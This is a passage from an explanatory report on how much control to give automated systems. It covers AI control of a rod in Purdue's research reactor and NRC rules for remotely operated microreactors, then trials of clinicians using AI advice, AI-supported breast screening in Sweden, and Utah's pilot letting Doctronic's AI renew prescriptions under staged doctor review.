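The delayed neutrons fall into six groups. Group *i* makes up a share *β*ᵢ of all neutrons and comes from material that decays at rate *λ*ᵢ. With the values that Theos and colleagues give for PUR-1, a reactivity of 0.09% makes the power grow 2.7-fold in a minute, and 0.27% does so in ten seconds. Above 0.75%, the total share of delayed neutrons, the reaction can sustain itself without them and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. A rod whose full travel changes reactivity by much less than 0.75% cannot cause that by itself, whatever commands it receives, so this limit holds even if a limit written in software fails.

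Software also imposes limits. One of Purdue's controllers predicts how the reactor will respond and plans the rod's movement within limits on power, reactivity and how fast power changes. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the work at Purdue, presented a related design in March. Rules first restrict the possible actions, and a learned model then forecasts the result of each remaining one. Another program scores the forecasts and picks the best action that would not break a safety limit. This protection depends on accurate forecasts, because a bad one could make a dangerous action appear safe.

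Besides these two limits, the reactor has its own safety controls, which shut it down automatically if a measurement passes a set threshold. These controls "always have the final say", according to the project's AI director at Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC's rules also require a licensed operator at the controls, who can shut the reactor down by hand. The test comes closest to level 3 on the NRC's scale, but the AI controlled so little that it could hardly affect safety.

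### What the small reactor can and cannot test

A digital twin is a computer model that uses live measurements from a real machine to track its state. Theos and colleagues ran theirs while operators took PUR-1 from zero to 10% power, then to 65% and back to zero, twice. Its power estimates differed from the measured values by 9.2% on average. An error of that size matters little in a control loop that keeps correcting itself against real measurements, but it matters more when the twin has to forecast whether an action is safe.

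A learned model of where the neutrons are in the core differed from detailed simulations by 3.6% on average, but by up to 70% in places, mostly near the control rods and at the edges. The largest percentage errors occurred where there were few neutrons, which makes them less alarming. The model's average error was 17.8% when compared with measurements from gold foils at the edge of the core.

Delay was a smaller problem than it is for a pilot landing a drone over a satellite link. The digital twin must finish each cycle within a second. Encrypting and sending the data took 0.39 seconds in Purdue's tests, which left 0.61 seconds for everything else. Only the detailed three-dimensional display sometimes took longer. If power is growing 2.7-fold in a minute, it rises by less than 2% in one second, so a one-second delay is tolerable. The link to Idaho may have been slower.

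If the connection drops, an estimator predicts the reactor's state from the last known one, using equations for how the reactor behaves, until measurements return. It also raises an alarm when a measurement differs too much from the prediction. At the paper's example setting, 5% of normal readings would trigger an alarm. With one check a second, that is 180 false alarms an hour, so the engineers look at how often alarms occur over time instead of reacting to each one.

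The sensor that measured the auxiliary rod's position was also sometimes wrong, because its sound waves bounced off nearby objects. The team moved the sensor and filtered its readings. Unlike the original MCAS, Purdue's reactor had a separate protection system to guard against a false reading.

The test did not include the problem that destroyed the core at Three Mile Island, which was decay heat after shutdown. PUR-1 sits in a pool of water that circulates without pumps, and it has very little decay heat. The Three Mile Island reactor still produced more than 150 megawatts just after it shut down, over 15,000 times PUR-1's full power. Ordinary control loops also already work well for holding the power steady. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces research on learned reactor controllers back to at least the 1990s and cites several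 recent studies in which such controllers followed changes in demand better than a simple loop with fixed settings. Following demand closely could save money, but it is not evidence that a learned controller would handle a leak or a stuck valve.

### Assistants that search documents

Most of the AI offered to American nuclear plants in 2026 is for finding information, not for moving control rods. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) describes the problem as finding the right item among decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance. The owner of Diablo Canyon, a plant in California, announced a search tool of this kind in November 2024.

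PUR-1 also has an assistant, which shows how such programs work. A user types a question in ordinary language, such as what conditions block a control rod from moving. The program finds relevant passages in the reactor's logs, technical specifications and procedures, and a language model writes an answer from them. The screen shows the answer and the steps the program took to reach it, along with the passages.

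Such a tool gives advice and cannot operate equipment. It is at level 1 if its answers don't affect safety or control, and at level 2 if an operator might act on them in a way that affects either. An answer that leaves out a step in a procedure could still cause an accident if an operator follows it. If the tool shows the original passages, the operator can catch the mistake by reading them, but automation bias makes the operator less likely to do so.

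### One operator for several reactors

Companies want remote control mainly for microreactors, which would each produce about 20 megawatts of electricity or less. A large plant can spread the cost of its operators over 50 times as much electricity, while the revenue from a microreactor in a remote town would barely cover a round-the-clock crew, if at all. Chatzidakis told Purdue University that staff could watch several reactors from a control room hundreds or thousands of miles away.

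The NRC has begun to change its rules to allow this. Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. NRC (2026) says the rules give companies more flexibility in design and operation, based on an analysis of the risks. In a 2024 draft, the commission proposed replacing fixed crew sizes with a staffing plan for each plant, and letting plants that would stay safe without human action use operators with a simpler form of licence.

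A second proposal, Part 57, covers microreactors and goes further. The NRC published it on 1 May as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). According to its summary, applicants could include equipment and programmes for operating a reactor from another site or autonomously. POWER Magazine adds that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The details were still open. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the commission asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous operation.

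The larger proposal of 1 July 2026, which runs to 553 pages according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, is mostly about subjects other than staffing and remote operation. Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026) lists the main subjects as construction, siting, quality assurance, licence renewal, decommissioning funds and fuel enrichment.

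An operator who oversees many reactors may have to help two at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one person watches ten reactors and each needs attention 1% of the time. If the problems are independent, two or more reactors will need help together about 0.4% of the time, or 37 hours a year. But the problems may not be independent, because a storm, a failed network or a faulty software update could affect all ten reactors at once. Fleet operation is therefore reasonable only if each reactor can stay safe without help for as long as the operator might be busy, which extends the old rule about the first 10 or 30 minutes.

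Taking over from the machine is dangerous in itself. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main test for higher levels of automation should be whether people and machines can hand control to each other at an acceptable risk. They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which staff did not properly complete a switch from automatic to manual control of a rod, and the power rose too high within about 40 seconds. That crew was in the plant's control room. A remote operator would have less feel for the reactor's condition and, as Bainbridge warned about people who only monitor, less practice in controlling it. Mascherona and colleagues rule out fully autonomous operation and assume that a person will stay involved.

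### What is allowed, proposed and forecast

Several microreactors and other small designs reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in 2026, but none of these milestones tested running a reactor without operators. The Antares Mark-0 was the first to reach criticality under a US Department of Energy pilot programme, in June (Patel, 2026, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). Aalo Atomics' test reactor had done the same by 4 July (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). In August, Westinghouse completed tests of its eVinci design at "zero power", a level too low to produce useful heat (Patel, 2026, *Westinghouse eVinci Reaches Criticality Milestone at Nevada Test Site*). No commercial microreactor was operating worldwide in spring 2026 (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting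 Its Rules*).

The NRC expects that it might license a microreactor under Part 57 in 6 to 12 months. Evidence that a reactor can run safely without a crew will take longer to collect, because a short period of safe operation proves little, just as a few safe flights prove little about an uncrewed aircraft.

| Status | Date | What it covers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | For decades | Automatic reactor trips that need no operator's consent |
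| Allowed | Since 1983 | Departures from the licence in an emergency, with a senior operator's approval |
| In use | By 2026 | AI that finds documents but cannot operate equipment |
| In force | 29 April 2026 | Part 53, with more flexible rules for advanced reactors |
| Demonstrated | Announced 13 July 2026 | Remote, automatic control of one auxiliary rod in a 10-kilowatt research reactor |
| Proposed | 1 May 2026 | Part 57, with remote or autonomous operation of microreactors and possibly one operator for a fleet |
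| Forecast | 6 to 12 months per licence | Faster approval of microreactors under Part 57 |
| Planned | No fixed date | Fleets of microreactors run from a distant control room |

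## Doctors and nurses who are given AI advice

Medical researchers can compare people with computers more easily than nuclear engineers, who cannot stage hundreds of reactor accidents. They can give the same written cases to clinicians alone, to an AI system alone, and to clinicians who can see the system's advice. In trials that compare all three, the AI system alone has scored highest, and clinicians who saw its advice have scored between the AI system and clinicians alone. Wrong advice can make clinicians perform much worse than they would with no advice. The strongest evidence from real patients comes from breast screening, where AI and radiologists together have done better than radiologists alone.

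### GPT-4 with and without a doctor

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so they could not have been in an AI system's training data. Half the doctors could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as well as their usual search engines and reference works, while the others had only the usual sources. Each doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders did not know which doctors had used GPT-4.

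The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 8 percentage points, so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

GPT-4's lead when working alone may come partly from how people used it. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions for its solo runs, while five of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had never used a language model before. The trial did not test this explanation. GPT-4 also had an easier job than a doctor in a clinic, because physicians had already interviewed each patient and written up the relevant facts.

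*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

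The result depended heavily on who was the better judge. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better alone, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). One set of experiments, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks, produced both outcomes:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
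| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column assumes that the person and the AI make independent errors, and that the person picks the right answer whenever either of them has it. The bird-watchers came close to that limit, but the people judging hotel reviews would have done better by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. That ability makes an override worthwhile. The person had the final say in over 95% of the systems they studied, including many where the person was less accurate than the AI.

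### Trials with newer models

Two randomised trials from 2026 include a result for AI alone and can be compared with the trial by Goh and colleagues. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them French kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 clinicians with a customised GPT system.

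| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that clinicians gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

Scores in different rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are fair. AI alone still scores highest in every row, but AI advice now helps much more than it did in the GPT-4 trial.

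Doctors in the kidney trial lost the rest of the lead far more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. Those in the AI group first named the three diagnoses they thought most likely, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could change their answers. In the 178 cases where the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer in only 85. Of 69 answers that were right at first, doctors changed one to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion.

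The same group scored only 25.4% before seeing the suggestions, compared with 37.2% for the doctors who had no AI. The group with AI may have put less effort into answers they knew they could revise. The rise from 25.4% to 57.5% therefore probably exaggerates the benefit, and the 20-point gap between the two groups' final scores is a better measure.

The customised system made disagreement harder to overlook. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then compared the two opinions and commented on where they differed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither score was significantly below the 90% that the AI scored alone.

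In one recent trial, an AI tool saved doctors time but made them no more accurate than ordinary search tools did. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises this trial, ALLIANCE, in which Kremer and colleagues gave 82 doctors complex rheumatology cases. The share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with a certified AI tool and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary search tools. The AI group took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. In the kidney trial, by contrast, the doctors without AI had no other resources to consult, which probably made GPT-5's help look larger than it would in a hospital.

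Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports that Tretow and colleagues pooled 42 studies up to June 2026 and found that language models slightly improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy on average (*g* = 0.22). A gain of that size would move the median doctor to about the 59th percentile. The benefit varied widely between specialties and models.

Whether AI advice helps also depends on the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients rather than diagnose them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October, Sánchez (2026) concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis. But he counts the trial by Goh and colleagues as the only randomised one, and both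 newer trials in the table found an improvement.

None of this shows that hospitals should let the AI decide alone. Written cases don't reproduce real practice, where information can be missing, contradictory or irrelevant. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review in which language models beat clinicians in only 33% of direct comparisons. The models did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

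*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) adds that the system chose tests with a lower estimated cost, but under simulated conditions. The study compared AI alone with doctors alone, so it doesn't show how well doctors would use the system's advice.

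### Nurses and misleading predictions

An average gain can hide a few cases in which AI advice does serious harm. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, designed an experiment to expose such cases and described it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to each review ten past intensive-care patients. An algorithm's predictions were good for some of these patients, mediocre for others and badly wrong for the rest.

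Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions:

- no AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- AI notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the notes

Participants performed well if they showed high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others. They did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

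Suppose participants' average concern without AI is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 4.8. A decline of 100% closes it, so participants can no longer tell the two groups apart. A decline of 120% reverses it, so they worry slightly more about the patients who are in no danger.

If every prediction were either the best or the worst kind, with a typical gain of 60% and a typical loss of 110%, about 65% would have to be the best kind to break even. In practice, most predictions fall between the two. But a missed emergency usually does more harm than needless concern, so an algorithm that often misses emergencies would need to be right more than about 65% of the time.

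The notes gave little protection. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed the notes even when they did not support it. Nurses without AI had easily handled some cases that the algorithm got wrong, so in principle the nurses and the algorithm could have corrected each other. Instead, the misleading prediction cancelled the nurses' advantage. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how much experience helps.

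Studies of doctors suggest that experience only partly protects them from being misled by wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, and the first ten suggestions had all been right.

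In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, trainees were right 66.5% of the time when a mock AI system was right and 41.5% when it was wrong. The difference was smaller among experts and could have been due to chance.

An AI system's failure to warn can do as much harm as a false warning. Ten British breast-screening readers, working without AI, found a median of 71% of a set of cancers that an AI system had failed to mark, but only 39% when they used the system. The students in Skitka's simulated flights made the same error of omission.

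In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. But wrong suggestions barely affected kidney specialists in the GPT-5 trial. They had written down their own answers first, which may have made them harder to sway, but they also missed half the benefit of good advice.

### How a Swedish trial divided work between AI and radiologists

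In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every woman's mammograms. The MASAI trial, with 105,934 participants, compared this with using AI to decide when a second radiologist is needed. The software, Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

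The radiologists also see the software's assessment, but they decide whether to call a woman back for tests. The AI therefore controls the number of readers but only advises on the diagnosis.

If a share *q* of examinations goes to two radiologists and the rest go to one, the average number of readings falls from 2 to 1 + *q*. The trial cut reading work by 44%, which means that about 12% of examinations had two readers. Sánchez gives the other main results:

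| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, about one more for every 700 women screened, without more false alarms. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller increase that could have been due to chance.

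Higher detection would be less reassuring if the single reader were missing dangerous cancers, so researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next appointment. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows that the new system was not much worse on this measure but does not show that it was better. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

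Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and detecting those is overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

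The allocation rule also has a weakness. In a separate study, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so about one in eight would have gone to a single radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which should help, but the trial's results strictly apply only to the version it tested.

MASAI had no group in which AI worked alone, but *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI outperformed radiologists in laboratory reading studies and did about as well as they had in ordinary screening. The two were therefore closely matched, which makes combining them more promising than combining doctors with GPT-4, which had an 18-point lead over them. Sánchez suggests that MASAI also succeeded because a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, whereas checking a suggested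 diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one.

Radiologists and AI can also be combined in a way that keeps their errors more independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading and avoids the danger that a radiologist will be less alert when the AI hasn't marked anything, but two radiologists still have to read every examination.

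### Losing skill in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when AI software marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. AI can also affect what doctors do when it is switched off.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

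This is the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted for people who hand work to machines, but the study cannot prove it. Patients were not randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive without the software.

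Even if the whole drop is real, the software may be worthwhile. A gain of 14.4 points with AI outweighs a loss of 6 points without it if doctors use AI in more than about 30% of examinations. In another trial the gain was only 8.8 points, which raises the threshold to about 40%. The calculation mixes patients from different countries and does not cover doctors who never acquired the skill because they trained with AI from the start.

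### Hinton's prediction after ten years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is instead growing, and that forecasters expect it to rise by at least 26% over the next three decades. Radiology has still adopted more AI than any other specialty. It accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026.

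Hinton was wrong about jobs but closer to the truth about ability, since AI now matches or exceeds radiologists on some tasks. The workforce may be growing because demand for scans is rising or because radiologists do work that the software doesn't, so its growth doesn't show that people read images better than AI. The 44% cut in reading work in Sweden comes closest to what he predicted, but that system still requires a radiologist for every examination.

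There are also sound reasons to keep the radiologist. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives the example of an AI system that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. If the system and the radiologist missed nodules independently, together they would overlook only 0.5%. To get that benefit without many false alarms, the radiologist has to recognise which of the system's findings are wrong.

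Nina Kottler, an AI executive at a radiology company, suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software. A radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a system that is 95% accurate must be accepting at least four errors. One who rejects 5% of the results is harder to assess, because they may be rejecting the wrong ones. Kottler also wants radiologists to know when a tool is weak, for example that it errs on 30% of scans when the patient has moved. Lee and See recommend this specific kind of trust.

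### Bringing aviation's rules into the clinic

In 2026 Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, proposed that medicine adopt lessons from flight automation. The group includes eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. They want clinicians to treat AI as a "digital copilot" while keeping responsibility for the patient themselves. The trials already provide some evidence on their five main proposals:

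| Proposal | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Clinicians regularly work without AI, and hospitals measure how well they do | Detection without AI fell in the Polish study, but nobody there tested whether practice prevents this |
| Trainees learn basic skills before they use AI | Trainees judging glaucoma depended more than experts on whether the AI was right |
| Clinicians reach a minimum standard of AI literacy | Wrong advice still misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of training |
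| Simulations include AI failures, and hospitals sometimes withdraw AI without notice | None of the trials described here tested this |
| Clinicians understand what a tool is doing, and stop using it when they don't | AI notes on the relevant data did not protect nurses from misleading predictions |

The most convincing proposal is for doctors to work regularly without AI. This resembles the manual practice that Bainbridge recommended, and it would let hospitals measure any loss of skill, which they could not detect otherwise. However, if the software does find more disease, doctors working without it would miss disease in some patients. Hospitals could reduce that risk by using old cases with known outcomes, or by having the AI check each case after the doctor has finished.

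Scoring clinicians requires a correct answer to compare theirs with, and medicine often has none that everyone accepts. Investigators can calculate from radar how far apart two aircraft passed, but the graders in the GPT-4 trial sometimes disagreed even though they allowed several correct answers. Their agreement was 0.66, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Scoring works better where a biopsy or later scan shows the correct diagnosis. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already regularly tests the people who read its images.

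Feedback is also much slower. A pilot learns within a minute whether a collision warning has worked, but a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, if at all. A poor system can therefore stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not have worked out these rates themselves because they see one alert at a time.

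Patients vary far more than aircraft of the same model, so a simulator can reproduce the aircraft a pilot will fly tomorrow but not the patients a clinician will see. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that aviation has stronger central oversight. They also point out that automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, while language models have no comparable limits and can give wrong answers that sound completely confident.

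The proposal also leaves out an important aviation rule, which is that pilots must obey a collision warning even when they doubt it. A general duty to obey AI would be wrong in medicine, because following a mistaken diagnosis can mean a needless operation, while obeying a mistaken collision warning may mean only a brief climb. The crew of the other aircraft also relies on the pilot to comply, and medicine usually has no equivalent.

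A narrower duty would make more sense where an AI system has a better record than the doctors using it. A doctor who rejects its diagnosis could be required to ask a colleague to review the case. In the kidney trial, that rule would have led to a second opinion in the 93 cases where doctors saw the right answer and did not adopt it.

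## Prescriptions written by AI in Utah

In the medical trials, clinicians could always reject the AI's suggestions. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to create a way for an AI system to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctronic's system must qualify for this autonomy in stages, and doctors check its early decisions before they are sent to a pharmacy. In October, a second company announced that Utah had authorised its system to issue initial prescriptions for acne.

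### How the sandbox works

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Its regulatory sandbox temporarily suspends particular state rules for one company so that officials can collect evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, runs the sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign any exemption. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

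The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft". The state's licensing division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. All other state law and all federal law still apply.

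### What happens when a patient asks for a renewal

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle, and software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
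4. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The system also hands the case to a doctor when the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Each renewal costs $4.

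The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances (drugs that the law restricts because people may abuse them), injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says it also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That seems inconsistent with including chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which the same memo proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

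### How many cases doctors check

| Phase | Renewals in the original agreement | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every one, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every one, afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The office later tightened the first step, so each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance. This is a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners.

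Even so, 250 cases can rule out only frequent errors. By the formula used for uncrewed aircraft, if none of 250 renewals in a group were dangerous, the group's true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one in 83. If none of 1,250 were dangerous, the rate could still be as high as about one in 420. The sampling in phase 3 would find rare errors slowly. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and one each month was dangerous, a doctor who read 10% of them would see a dangerous one about once every ten months.

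### Results so far

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports figures that Doctronic gave the state and that journalists obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most. The drug list has nine classes. If each class is a separate group, and only renewals the AI completed count toward the 250 needed to leave phase 1, at most two classes can have reached that number by then. At least seven would still have been in phase 1, with a doctor approving every renewal in advance.

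Doctronic says its AI agreed with doctors in 97% of cases, with no adverse events. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation first may be more likely to agree with it because of automation bias, so the agreement rate may not reflect accuracy. The other 3% would be about 18 cases in 600, and their importance depends on what the AI and the doctors disagreed about.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its own assessment, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated the system's disagreements with doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The lack of reported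 harm is only mildly reassuring, since a patient on the wrong dose may feel well for months.

Doctronic's application also cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the company's AI and the clinician chose the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatments in 99.2%. Doctronic's chief executive co-authored the study, which did not test prescription renewals.

### The medical board's objection

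On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. Its members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without that review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

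Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that doctors were still approving every renewal, medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could cancel it if safety fell short. Their reply gave a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases, when doctors would no longer approve renewals in advance.

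The dispute continued into the summer. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged it to press for strong safeguards.

Doctronic had argued in its application that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. The AI office made a similar case in its May memo, noting that doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency supply based on the pharmacy's records alone. Delay also does harm. The memo cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with people not taking medicines as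 prescribed, although easier renewals would help only people who have trouble getting the prescription.

It is fair to compare the AI with the refills people actually get, but the memo also concedes the board's best point, which is that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness, and Doctronic does not necessarily have it. Someone whose kidneys are failing may feel well and answer every question honestly. The decisive fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, is then in a laboratory result that the system does not have.

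The office decided not to require access to patients' records, because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video consultation, and note the reason if they decline.

A stricter rule for riskier drugs makes more sense than one rule for all 190. Suppose wrongly renewing a blood thinner is 200 times as bad as sending the patient to a doctor unnecessarily. The AI should then refer the patient to a doctor whenever the chance of a problem exceeds 1/201, about 0.5%. For an allergy tablet, if a wrong renewal is only 5 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold would be 1/6, about 17%.

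The office moved in this direction. For three drugs that reduce clotting, its memo proposed a doctor's visit after about 90 days and screening questions about bleeding. The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the office has since done so. The medical board failed to stop the pilot, but some of its members now review new proposals through a working group.

### Who is liable

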